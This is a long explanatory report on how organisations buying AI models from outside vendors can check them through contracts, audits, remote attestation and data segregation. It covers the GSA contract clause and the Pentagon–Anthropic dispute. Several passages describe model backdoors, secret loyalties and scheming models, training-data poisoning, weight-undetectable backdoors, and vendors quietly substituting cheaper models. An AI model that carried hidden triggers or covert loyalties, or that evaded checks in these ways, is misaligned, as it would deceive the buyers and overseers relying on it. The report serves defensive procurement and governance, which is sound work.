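# Contracts, audits, remote attestation and data segregation for AI models trained by an outside vendor

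## What a buyer cannot see when someone else trains the model

An externally trained model is an AI model that one organisation trains and another uses. The organisation that uses it is the buyer, whether it rents the model, commissions it or downloads it for free. The company that trained it is the vendor. Most organisations that use AI are buyers. The AI governance writer Patel observes in *How to Govern Externally Provided AI* that almost all enterprises now build their AI applications on models that other companies trained, and that fewer train their own.

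A buyer can see the model's answers, but usually not which data was used in training, how much training took place, or whether anyone interfered with it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a "visibility gap", in which clients hand over data and instructions but have no independent way to check that the provider did the work they paid for.

### How training works, and what can go wrong in it

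An insurer might want software to sort incoming letters into claims, complaints and changes of address. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as a pairing of code and weights. The weights are a very long list of numbers that determine what the model does, and they are set by training. A program feeds the model an example letter, compares the answer with the right one, adjusts the weights so that the next answer is a little closer, and repeats this a great many times. An engineer can read the code but can't look up an entry for "complaint" in the weights, because what the model has learned is spread across all of them, as *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) explains.

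The insurer will probably have the vendor take a general model and continue training it on, say, 20,000 of the insurer's past letters, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change all the model's weights, or it can leave them frozen and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one customer that stays separate from the base model. A widely used method called low-rank adaptation uses two narrow grids of numbers to represent the changes to a large grid of weights. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million), an adapter of rank 64, the setting in Jin and colleagues' tests, needs 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, or roughly 3% as many. A vendor can therefore run one base model for all its customers and swap in a different adapter for each one.

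Hash commitments and trusted execution environments (TEEs) come up repeatedly in this field. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash. A vendor makes a hash commitment by publishing the hash in advance. If it publishes the hash in March, anyone with access to the file in June can recompute it and check whether the file is still the same. A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can report which software it has loaded. If a vendor's server processed the insurer's letters inside a TEE, the vendor's administrators could not read them, even though they control everything else on that machine.

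A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered only by inputs its maker knows. The insurer's model might sort every letter correctly except those containing one odd phrase, which it always passes as valid claims. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give graver examples, such as a coding model that writes subtle security holes when it detects that it is working on US government software. They distinguish backdoors from secret loyalties, where a model works for a particular person or organisation across many situations without needing a trigger. They rate secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat because a scheming model is so hard to detect.

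### Four ways to obtain a model

How much a buyer can check depends first on who holds what, and that varies with the arrangement.

The simplest arrangement is to use a finished model over an API, an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The insurer sends a letter and gets back a category. Everything else stays with the vendor, including a record of the letter. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It keeps them longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or other people. Retention also differs by feature, and uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set.

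Often a cloud company runs the model, rather than the buyer or the model's maker. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several makers, the maker delivers a copy of its model and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs it in accounts that the maker cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the maker therefore has no access to prompts or logs. But the maker's access can differ between models and change quickly. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to switch on a setting that let AWS keep their prompts and answers and share them with the maker. By November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS kept the traffic for up to 30 days and did not share it with the maker.

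In the second arrangement, the buyer uploads its examples and pays to fine-tune a vendor's base model on them. The tuned model stays on the vendor's or the cloud host's machines. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models among others, says that the models' makers cannot see a customer's training data, that only that customer can use the tuned model, and that the customer can delete it. Authorised Microsoft employees may read prompts flagged by its abuse monitoring, unless the customer has been approved for modified monitoring. AWS likewise says that tuning creates a private copy for the customer. "Private" here means that other customers can't use the copy, though the buyer typically can't look inside it.

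A buyer can also commission a training run through a service such as Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge*, which covers every stage from initial training on large internal datasets to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a customer's own policies and tasks. Its named customers include Ericsson, ASML and the European Space Agency. The work can run on Mistral's machines or in the customer's own data centre. Mistral's head of product says "we don't see anything of it" when the work runs in the customer's data centre, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. If so, the buyer would know who sees the data, but not what the vendor's training software and starting model bring in with them.

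Finally, the buyer can download open weights, which are trained weights that a developer lets anyone run on their own machines. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that such models made up more than half of those commercially available in 2025. The buyer then has the whole file but no record of how it was made, and the file may contain hidden code. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that several freely shared models in 2023 and early 2024 contained code that could steal data or let attackers run programs on the user's computer.

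| Arrangement | Buyer's data | Weights | Logs of prompts and answers | Serving machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model over an API | Vendor or cloud host receives every prompt | Vendor, plus the cloud host if there is one | Vendor or cloud host, often for up to 30 days | Vendor or cloud host |
| Fine-tuning on a vendor's base model | Vendor or cloud host, usually until the buyer deletes it | Vendor or cloud host; the tuned version is for the buyer's use only | Vendor or cloud host | Vendor or cloud host |
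| Commissioned training run | Depends on the contract; can stay with the buyer | Depends on the contract | Whoever runs the model | Depends on the contract |
| Downloaded open weights | Buyer | Buyer, and anyone else who downloads them | Buyer | Buyer, or a host it rents from |

### Five claims a buyer may want supported

When a buyer says it wants to "trust" a model, it may mean any of these:

1. The vendor used the buyer's data only as agreed.
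2. The vendor trained the model as agreed.
3. The model has no hidden behaviour.
4. The model answering today is the one that someone checked.
5. Service will continue on the agreed terms.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. In Jin and colleagues' illustration of under-training, a client pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and the vendor makes one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the contracted work. The vendor has not leaked any data or planted anything in the model, and the model may pass a rough check and show its weakness only on unusual inputs. A vendor can also follow the contract exactly and still deliver a model with a backdoor, because the backdoor was already in the base model.

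Checking a model once doesn't guarantee that the buyer will get the same model next month. To save money, the provider might replace the tuned model with a cheaper one or return stored answers to similar requests, and a buyer using the API would see only plausible text.

Vendors can withdraw a service or change its terms, and this has already caught buyers out. In May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for faster action. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for its most capable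 models on 9 June 2026, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic has a serious reason for this, since some attacks show up only across many requests, and its other models stayed on the old terms. Customers that had planned to use the newest model with zero retention still had to give up one or the other.

Which claims take the most work to verify depends on the arrangement between buyer and vendor. A buyer that downloads open weights and runs them itself sends the vendor no data, controls which model file it uses, and doesn't depend on the vendor's servers. It still needs to know how the model was trained and whether anything is hidden in the file, and for that it may have little more to rely on than a public licence and a description written by the developer.

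### Who might break them

Vendor carelessness probably deserves more attention than it gets. Different teams tend to handle each stage of a model's life and store the weights in separate places between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that incorrect storage permissions could let an insider alter the weights undetected. A careless vendor will give wrong answers on a security questionnaire while believing them to be true.

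A vendor may also gain from breaking the contract. It can save computing costs by skipping training or substituting a cheaper model, and it could use a customer's data to improve its own products. A vendor that does this will give answers to the questionnaire that look the same as an honest vendor's.

People acting against the vendor, from inside or outside, could also tamper with the model. An employee could add poisoned examples to a training set and delete them after the run, so anyone who later asks to see the dataset gets a clean one. Outsiders may not need access to the vendor's systems, since they can post poisoned text on the public internet, where vendors gather training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They consider states the most likely attackers and think criminals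 have easier ways to make money. They also single out executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. If an executive is the attacker, it is hard to say whether the attack comes from an insider or the vendor itself.

A government can force a vendor to break a commitment it would rather keep. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had been available for three days when AWS announced on 12 June 2026 that Anthropic had asked it to cut off access for all users, citing a US export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026).

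Whether a financial penalty protects the buyer depends on the threat. It may well restrain a vendor tempted to cut corners, but it doesn't apply to an intruder, who hasn't signed the contract, and a vendor under a government order may prefer paying the penalty to defying the order.

### Promises, inspections and proofs

Buyers can ask for four safeguards. Contract terms set what the vendor may do and what it owes if it breaks them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends terms including a ban on training with customer data, audit rights, warranties about the origin of training data, and prompt notice of breaches. Data segregation keeps the buyer's data and anything derived from it, such as an adapter, separate from other customers' data and out of the vendor's own training. Remote attestation provides a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check which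 software a trusted execution environment (TEE) has loaded. In a third-party audit, someone independent of both vendor and buyer examines the vendor or the model.

A vendor can promise almost anything in a contract that the parties can write down, including future conduct, which no test can check. The contract alone is not evidence that the vendor kept those promises.

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor inspected and when. Patel points out that checks made before signing show a vendor only at that time, while vendors keep changing their products. The finished model's behaviour alone is weak evidence of how it was trained, since a provider can skip work and keep the overall scores up. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, finds that replaying the training process gives more direct evidence. Even full access to the weights has limits. In *Statistically Undetectable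 Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, for one class of neural networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no examination of the weights will reliably find.

Attestation and a match against a hash commitment are both technical proofs. They rest on cryptography or hardware, so a dishonest vendor can't produce them just by lying. However, each proof covers something very narrow. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes signing a model's weights so that a platform can verify exactly which saved version it is running, but a signed version with a backdoor will also pass that check.

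Data segregation can fall under any of the three, because a buyer might have only the vendor's word that its data is kept separate, or an auditor's report, or in some set-ups a hardware proof. Segregation is useful mainly because it reduces how much the buyer has to take on trust, since a vendor can't misuse data it never received.

Proofs of the computation itself exist, but they take a lot of computing time. Jin and colleagues cite a cryptographic system that adds up to 15 minutes to the time a model with 13 billion weights takes to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word). Training involves far more computation than that. For most large models, the buyer therefore has to start from the vendor's account of the training and make sure the vendor faces penalties if that account is false.

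## Writing the contract

A contract settles who pays if the vendor's account of its work is false, and it can require the vendor to produce records that would show whether the account is true. It can't stop an engineer from copying the buyer's letters into a training set or alert anyone when that happens. For each clause, the buyer needs to know what evidence would reveal a breach and whether the contract gives it a right to that evidence, because a clause the buyer can't check mostly binds vendors that would have behaved well anyway.

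### The GSA clause and its drafts

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has published a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that is detailed enough to serve as an example. It took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model (LLM) is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause is a "class deviation", a policy that departs from GSA's ordinary rules and lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into regulation, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

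Earlier federal guidance had already set some contract terms. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which directed agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", and to charge vendors for decommissioning if an agency ends a contract over non-compliance. Much of the later argument was about the executive order, which has little to do with protecting data.

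GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes new exceptions, such as one for an LLM embedded in a word processor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions, including that GSA would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause.

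| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for embedded and incidental uses | LLM products bought for government use, including document and productivity tools |
| Companies below the main contractor | Main contractor answers for every provider of the AI system | Duties pass down to four named roles | Duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
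| Notice within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incident | Incident | Material violation of the clause |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Some provisions are harder to trace between drafts. The March draft banned training on government data, required logical segregation (software controls that separate customers' data) and allowed human review only where strictly necessary ("eyes off" handling). A summary of the June draft by PubKGroup, a procurement news service, still lists the training ban and strict limits on access. Crowell & Moring add that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the duty to supply documents.

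Published commentary doesn't make clear whether these four provisions are in the final clause. Will's account of the changes since June doesn't mention that any were removed, which is weak evidence that all four remain. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so anyone copying the clause should check the official text for each provision. An agency following the 2025 memorandum would need a training ban in any case.

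### Ownership, permitted use and training

Ownership comes first because the later clauses depend on what counts as the buyer's data. GSA's March draft gave the government ownership of its inputs, the system's outputs, and any model fine-tuned for it under the contract. The vendor kept its base model and could use government data only to perform and support the contract, unless the contracting officer approved another use in writing. Equivalent wording for the insurer would cover its 20,000 letters, the categories the model assigns to them, and the adapter trained on them.

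Data about usage is harder to classify. A vendor that never reads a letter can still see that the insurer's requests about flood damage tripled in a week. The June draft called this sort of information "government usage context" but, as an article in Lawfare pointed out, did not define the phrase. The final clause does define it. In Wiley Rein's summary, it means records that exist because the government used the LLM and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. The definition covers records in the aggregate as well as individually, which matters because a year of timestamps may show when an agency is preparing something even though a single timestamp reveals nothing.

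Access logs would show misuse, such as an employee opening files with no support request to explain it. The March draft required contractors to log and justify all human access and to make the log visible to the government. A buyer without the right to see the log will probably learn of misuse only by accident, if at all.

The training ban in the March draft covered training, fine-tuning "or otherwise improving" AI models, including models that third parties operate. The phrase "or otherwise improving" is worth copying because, without it, a vendor could use the insurer's letters to choose between two versions of its product and correctly argue that it had trained nothing on them. The draft also counted anonymised and synthetic data as government data, so a vendor could not remove the names and train on the rest.

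Breaches of this ban are the hardest to prove. The best evidence is the vendor's list of the datasets used in each training run, which the buyer will see only if the contract requires the vendor to share it. The buyer can also plant canaries, unique made-up records whose effect on a later model reveals that the vendor used the data. Either kind of evidence may concern a model released after the contract ends, so the ban and the duty to keep training records should outlast the contract.

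### Deletion and the certificate

At the end of the contract, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, and document the deletion in writing. The technology writer Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, quotes the final clause as naming "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies, backups and derivatives. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, mostly for searching.) The March draft covered copies, backups and derivatives but did not name the four quoted items. Naming them helps because an administrator who has deleted the uploaded letters may believe the deletion is complete. Zava recommends agreeing on the format of the deletion record before signing, and checking that it covers every item.

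The certificate is still only the vendor's claim that the deletion happened. A tuned model that answers requests after its supposed deletion date would contradict that claim, as would a backup catalogue that still lists the files. Whether deletion can remove what a base model has already learned is a separate technical question.

The buyer should export what it needs before deletion starts, and it should have the right to halt deletion if it suspects a breach, because the files due to be destroyed may be evidence. GSA's March draft let the government countermand deletion in writing and required contractors to preserve logs and forensic images for at least 90 days after a security incident.

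### Subcontractors

The insurer's contract binds only the company that signed it. If that company rents a base model from one firm and computers from another, its promise not to train on the letters gives little protection unless both firms have made the same promise. A flowdown clause addresses this by requiring the main contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

The flowdown requirement in the final GSA clause covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM, if they handle government data. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. Wiley Rein reports that the contractor must demonstrate compliance through the flowdown terms, records of its checks and "subcontractor attestations". These are signed company statements, unlike the hardware reports used in remote attestation.

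Nvidia had asked for this approach over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for confidentiality, but it leaves a gap for a buyer worried about hidden behaviour. A developer that trained the base model but never receives the buyer's data appears to owe nothing under the flowdown, even though a backdoor could have come from it. A private buyer can partly fill the gap by requiring the main contractor to warrant where the base model came from and how it was trained, and to pay if the warranty is false.

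Evidence of a breach might be a network record of letters going to a company that is not on the agreed list. Sometimes the buyer can find evidence before signing, because a subcontractor's public terms may permit what the main contract forbids. Reading those terms takes an afternoon. The March draft also required 30 days' notice before a new provider joined, giving the buyer time to read that provider's terms.

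### Changes to the model

Under the final clause, a contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the model's output more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated the change, and what negative effects the contractor found.

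The deadline for notice starts running when the contractor identifies the change. This is a weakness, because a vendor that doesn't test its updates may never identify a change and so never owe a notice. A private buyer could have the deadline run from the day the change goes live, at least for changes the vendor made on purpose.

The buyer's best evidence is its own dated test results. Suppose the insurer runs the same 1,000 letters through the model every week, and accuracy falls from 95% to 91% with no notice from the vendor. Those 40 more wrong answers overall would be good grounds for demanding an explanation, but they would not prove that the vendor knew about the drop.

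For planned replacements, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The phrase "reasonable efforts" weakens this requirement considerably. A vendor that allowed nine days of overlap for a major version would breach a fixed 30-day requirement, but under this wording it could argue that nine days was all it could manage.

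The contractor may not control the date. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava describes a recent case in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to shut down on the same day. A buyer relying on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

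### Testing and audit rights

The government may run its own automated assessments of the LLM, covering bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. Zava notes that this right covers the system as deployed and configured for its users, and that contractors must make best efforts to provide the tools for these assessments. If the government could not test the deployed system, a vendor could offer a separate test version that behaves better than the one in service.

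The March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, told GSA that government contracts must be predictable and stable for its members to invest in them. Secret tests make contracts less predictable, and vendors have a fair complaint if they can lose a contract over a test they have never seen. But a vendor that has the questions can tune its model to them, and the score is then weak evidence of how the model handles other inputs. A workable compromise is to publish the criteria and some sample questions and keep the remaining questions private.

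The final clause also requires the contractor to summarize what an AI agent did before answering. The summary must cover intermediate actions, retrieval sources, human reviewers' access and decisions about which model handled a request, where the system performs and records these functions. The record of which model was used could expose a provider that quietly sends work to a cheaper model. Zava reports the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

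None of this gives the buyer access to the vendor's training records. The March draft called for only "existing commercial documentation", and the June exemption for trade secrets would have narrowed even that, since vendors often treat their data sources and training methods as trade secrets. A buyer that wants an outside auditor to see training logs needs a separate clause granting that right, with terms on who picks the auditor, how quickly the vendor must grant access after a request, what the auditor may copy and who pays. Confidentiality terms can let the auditor read trade secrets without passing them to the buyer. A breach of the access right is at least easy to detect, because the buyer knows when it made the request and whether the vendor opened the records by the deadline.

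### Incidents, liability and exit

The final version of the clause gives a contractor 72 hours to report a material violation of it. This covers conduct that an ordinary security notice would miss. For example, if the vendor's own staff train a product on the insurer's letters, they violate the contract without causing a security breach. The March draft was more specific about security incidents. It covered suspected as well as confirmed ones, and required daily updates until the contractor had resolved the matter.

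The buyer can prove that notice was late if it can compare the first entry in the vendor's internal incident log with the date of the notice. Without the log, the vendor's account of when it found out is hard to challenge. The contract should therefore include a right to see incident records along with the notice deadline.

If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the price of the affected task or delivery order. On a $4 million order, the cap is $1 million, however much it costs to remove the system. A private buyer should negotiate a separate, higher limit for misuse of its data, because the harm from misuse isn't tied to the price of the order.

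Exit terms determine whether the buyer can use its other rights in practice. An insurer that can't sort its letters without the vendor will hesitate to suspend the service, whatever the contract allows. The March draft required tools to export all government data in open, machine-readable formats, with enough structure to rebuild it elsewhere. A fine-tuned model is harder to move. The buyer may own the adapter, but an adapter works only with its base model, which the vendor keeps. The buyer needs either a licence to run the base model elsewhere or enough time to tune another one. A trial export during the pilot, while the buyer can still withdraw, will show whether the export works.

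### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, as Will reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

Several objections concerned ownership. The law firm Alston & Bird collected comments asking GSA to exclude logs and metadata from the definition of outputs, and warning that companies might invest less in AI if the government owned outputs derived from their existing material. GSA made concessions on both points, excluding technical system-level information and the contractor's background data from the final definition. The government probably loses little by this, provided the new definition of usage context still protects revealing logs.

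The June draft's duties flowed down to companies throughout the LLM supply chain, including some with no part in the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the flowdown obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may have no dealings with the people who download its files, and nobody can make it sign anything. BSA, a software industry group, argued that companies providing an LLM service probably couldn't comply without building and running custom systems for the government.

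GSA responded by tying flowdown to the handling of data. It also stopped requiring contractors to pass rules on foreign control down to open-source components and to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. The exemption did not cover models released with only their weights. The distinction makes sense for buyers, because outsiders can inspect published training data.

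GSA also removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, who welcomed the change. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that people could read that phrase in very different ways. Private buyers will struggle to prove a breach of a standard that neither side can define.

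GSA did not yield to commenters who complained that the clause overrides standard commercial licence terms. The final version still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

### European and commercial terms

The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI are voluntary. The March 2025 version has a full form for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter form for others. The clauses address how the supplier built the system more directly than GSA's do, with terms on training data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. They leave liability, payment and most intellectual property terms to the main contract, so a public body that attached them and did nothing else would impose many duties on the supplier without any agreed liability for breaching them.

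Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding law, but covers only personal data. A company that processes such data for a customer must follow the customer's documented instructions, get authorisation for any subcontractors and bind them to the same duties. When the work ends, it must delete or return the data, whichever the customer chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. It must also give the customer the information needed to show that it complies, and submit to audits, including inspections. If it starts deciding what the data is for, the law treats it as a controller, with a controller's full responsibilities. The insurer's letters are full of personal data, so in Europe it would have these rights against its vendor from the start, but they would not cover a change of model or a backdoor.

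Ordinary commercial terms now largely cover training on customer data. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, suggests that lawyers look for a ban on using customer data to improve services without explicit written consent, and large vendors' business terms often contain something close to it. Microsoft, for example, promises not to use customers' data to improve its own or third parties' products. Commercial terms tend to fall short on evidence and liability. Vendors usually offer a standard audit report instead of access to training records, and they commonly cap liability at about a year's fees. A small buyer won't get all of GSA's terms by asking, but it may get a few, and the rights to evidence are probably the ones to press for.

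### When a penalty deters

A vendor tempted to break the contract can compare what it would gain with what it should expect to lose. Let g be the gain from a breach, p the chance that the buyer detects it, and L the loss that the buyer can then recover. Breaching is worth g − p × L to the vendor on average. A vendor that cares only about money will keep its promise when this is negative, which means when

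p × L > g

Suppose training on the buyer's data is worth $5 million to the vendor, and the contract caps liability at $10 million. To deter the vendor, the chance of detection must then exceed 50%. At 30%, the vendor expects to lose $3 million and comes out $2 million ahead by cheating. With a cap of $2 million, even a vendor certain of being caught would gain more than it paid. If the buyer would catch only one breach in ten, the cap would have to exceed $50 million, which few vendors would accept.

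To recover money for a breach, the buyer must prove it as well as detect it. If the buyer notices 60% of breaches and can prove half of those, the vendor's chance of paying is 30%, and the $10 million cap no longer deters it. Better records could let the buyer prove 90% of the breaches it notices, which raises the chance of paying to 54%. An honest vendor should accept this more easily than a higher cap, since good records take some storage but may help show it did nothing wrong. The contract can also presume a breach when the vendor can't produce the records it agreed to keep.

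The insurer may also recover much less than the cap. If the vendor used the insurer's letters to improve its product and no letter leaked, the insurer might struggle to show any loss. The parties can agree in advance on a fixed sum for a breach, although a court may refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion to the harm or to the interest it protects.

A vendor whose breach is exposed can lose other customers as well as having to pay damages. If that lost business is worth $15 million, its total loss is $25 million and the 50% threshold falls to 20%. GDPR fines add to the loss, though the buyer doesn't receive them. For a large vendor with a reputation to protect, these losses probably matter more than the cap. They matter less for a small vendor close to bankruptcy, which can't pay $10 million whatever the contract says. The calculation also assumes that the vendor is free to choose,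 which may not be true under a court order or government pressure.

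## Planning for courts, governments and vendor failure

Contract rights protect the buyer less when a court or government overrides the vendor's promises, or when the vendor goes bankrupt. Many commercial contracts excuse a vendor that is obeying a legal order, so the buyer has to take precautions beforehand.

### A court order to keep data

In early 2025, OpenAI's policy was to erase a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing the company over copyright, argued that deleted conversations might include evidence of people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

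According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but the district judge upheld it in June. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already saved. If the insurer had sent a letter through the ordinary API that June, the letter could have stayed on OpenAI's servers long after its promised deletion date because of a lawsuit that didn't involve the insurer.

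European buyers have a further problem because the GDPR's exception for data that a vendor is legally required to keep applies only when EU or member state law imposes the requirement. A US court order to keep data doesn't qualify, so a vendor under one may have to violate either the order or the GDPR.

A contract can require the vendor to tell the buyer about such an order, store the retained data separately and resume deletion when the order ends. Those terms are worth having, but in 2025 only zero retention would have kept an API customer's letters out of the saved logs.

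### A government order to stop service

The export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw its newest models in June 2026 kept them offline for nineteen days. De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that customers had no warning and that the government had published neither its criteria nor a route to reinstatement. An insurer that relied on the models to process 1,000 letters a day would have had 19,000 waiting by the end. Contract notice periods don't help here because they only work when the vendor chooses the withdrawal date.

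News reports at the time named only Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so a customer that had kept an older model working could probably have used that instead. Switching to another company's newest model might have been harder. De Mooy notes that in the same period OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week restricted rollout, while the government was informally reviewing new models.

### When the vendor runs out of money

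Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft that sold AI-assisted app development, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings. A lender had seized $37 million from its accounts. Customers whose apps depended on Builder.ai's platform had little time to get their apps' code and find somewhere else to run it.

Whoever takes charge of an insolvent company has to raise money for its creditors, and may be able to sell customer data to do so. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, its customers' data was part of the business on sale. A contract clause giving the customer ownership of its data and adapter helps, because the vendor's creditors have no claim on property the vendor never owned.

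US bankruptcy law also gives some protection to customers that license intellectual property from a company that goes bankrupt. If the company's trustee cancels the licence, the customer can keep using what it licensed, provided it keeps paying royalties. But the trustee doesn't have to keep servers running, so this protection is much more useful to a buyer that has a copy of the weights than to one that rents access over an API.

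### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest public argument about a vendor's power over its model concerns a buyer that ran the model on its own systems. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) were looser than the commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

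In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

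On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

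Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the security case in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain backdoors. He later added that Anthropic had expected the military to call for permission before any exception to its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

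Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it hands over a finished model and then cannot see prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions.

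The government then changed its argument, saying it feared that Anthropic would "poison" an updated model before delivering it. Lin pointed out that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. In her reading, the statute was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover open disagreement over contract terms. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

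The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the designation made under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it had refused to suspend that designation. The law firm Jones Walker writes that the court also asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. According to the legal news site Law & Crime, Anthropic replied that Hegseth had dropped his claim about control of deployed models and now relied on the fear of hidden limits that testing might miss.

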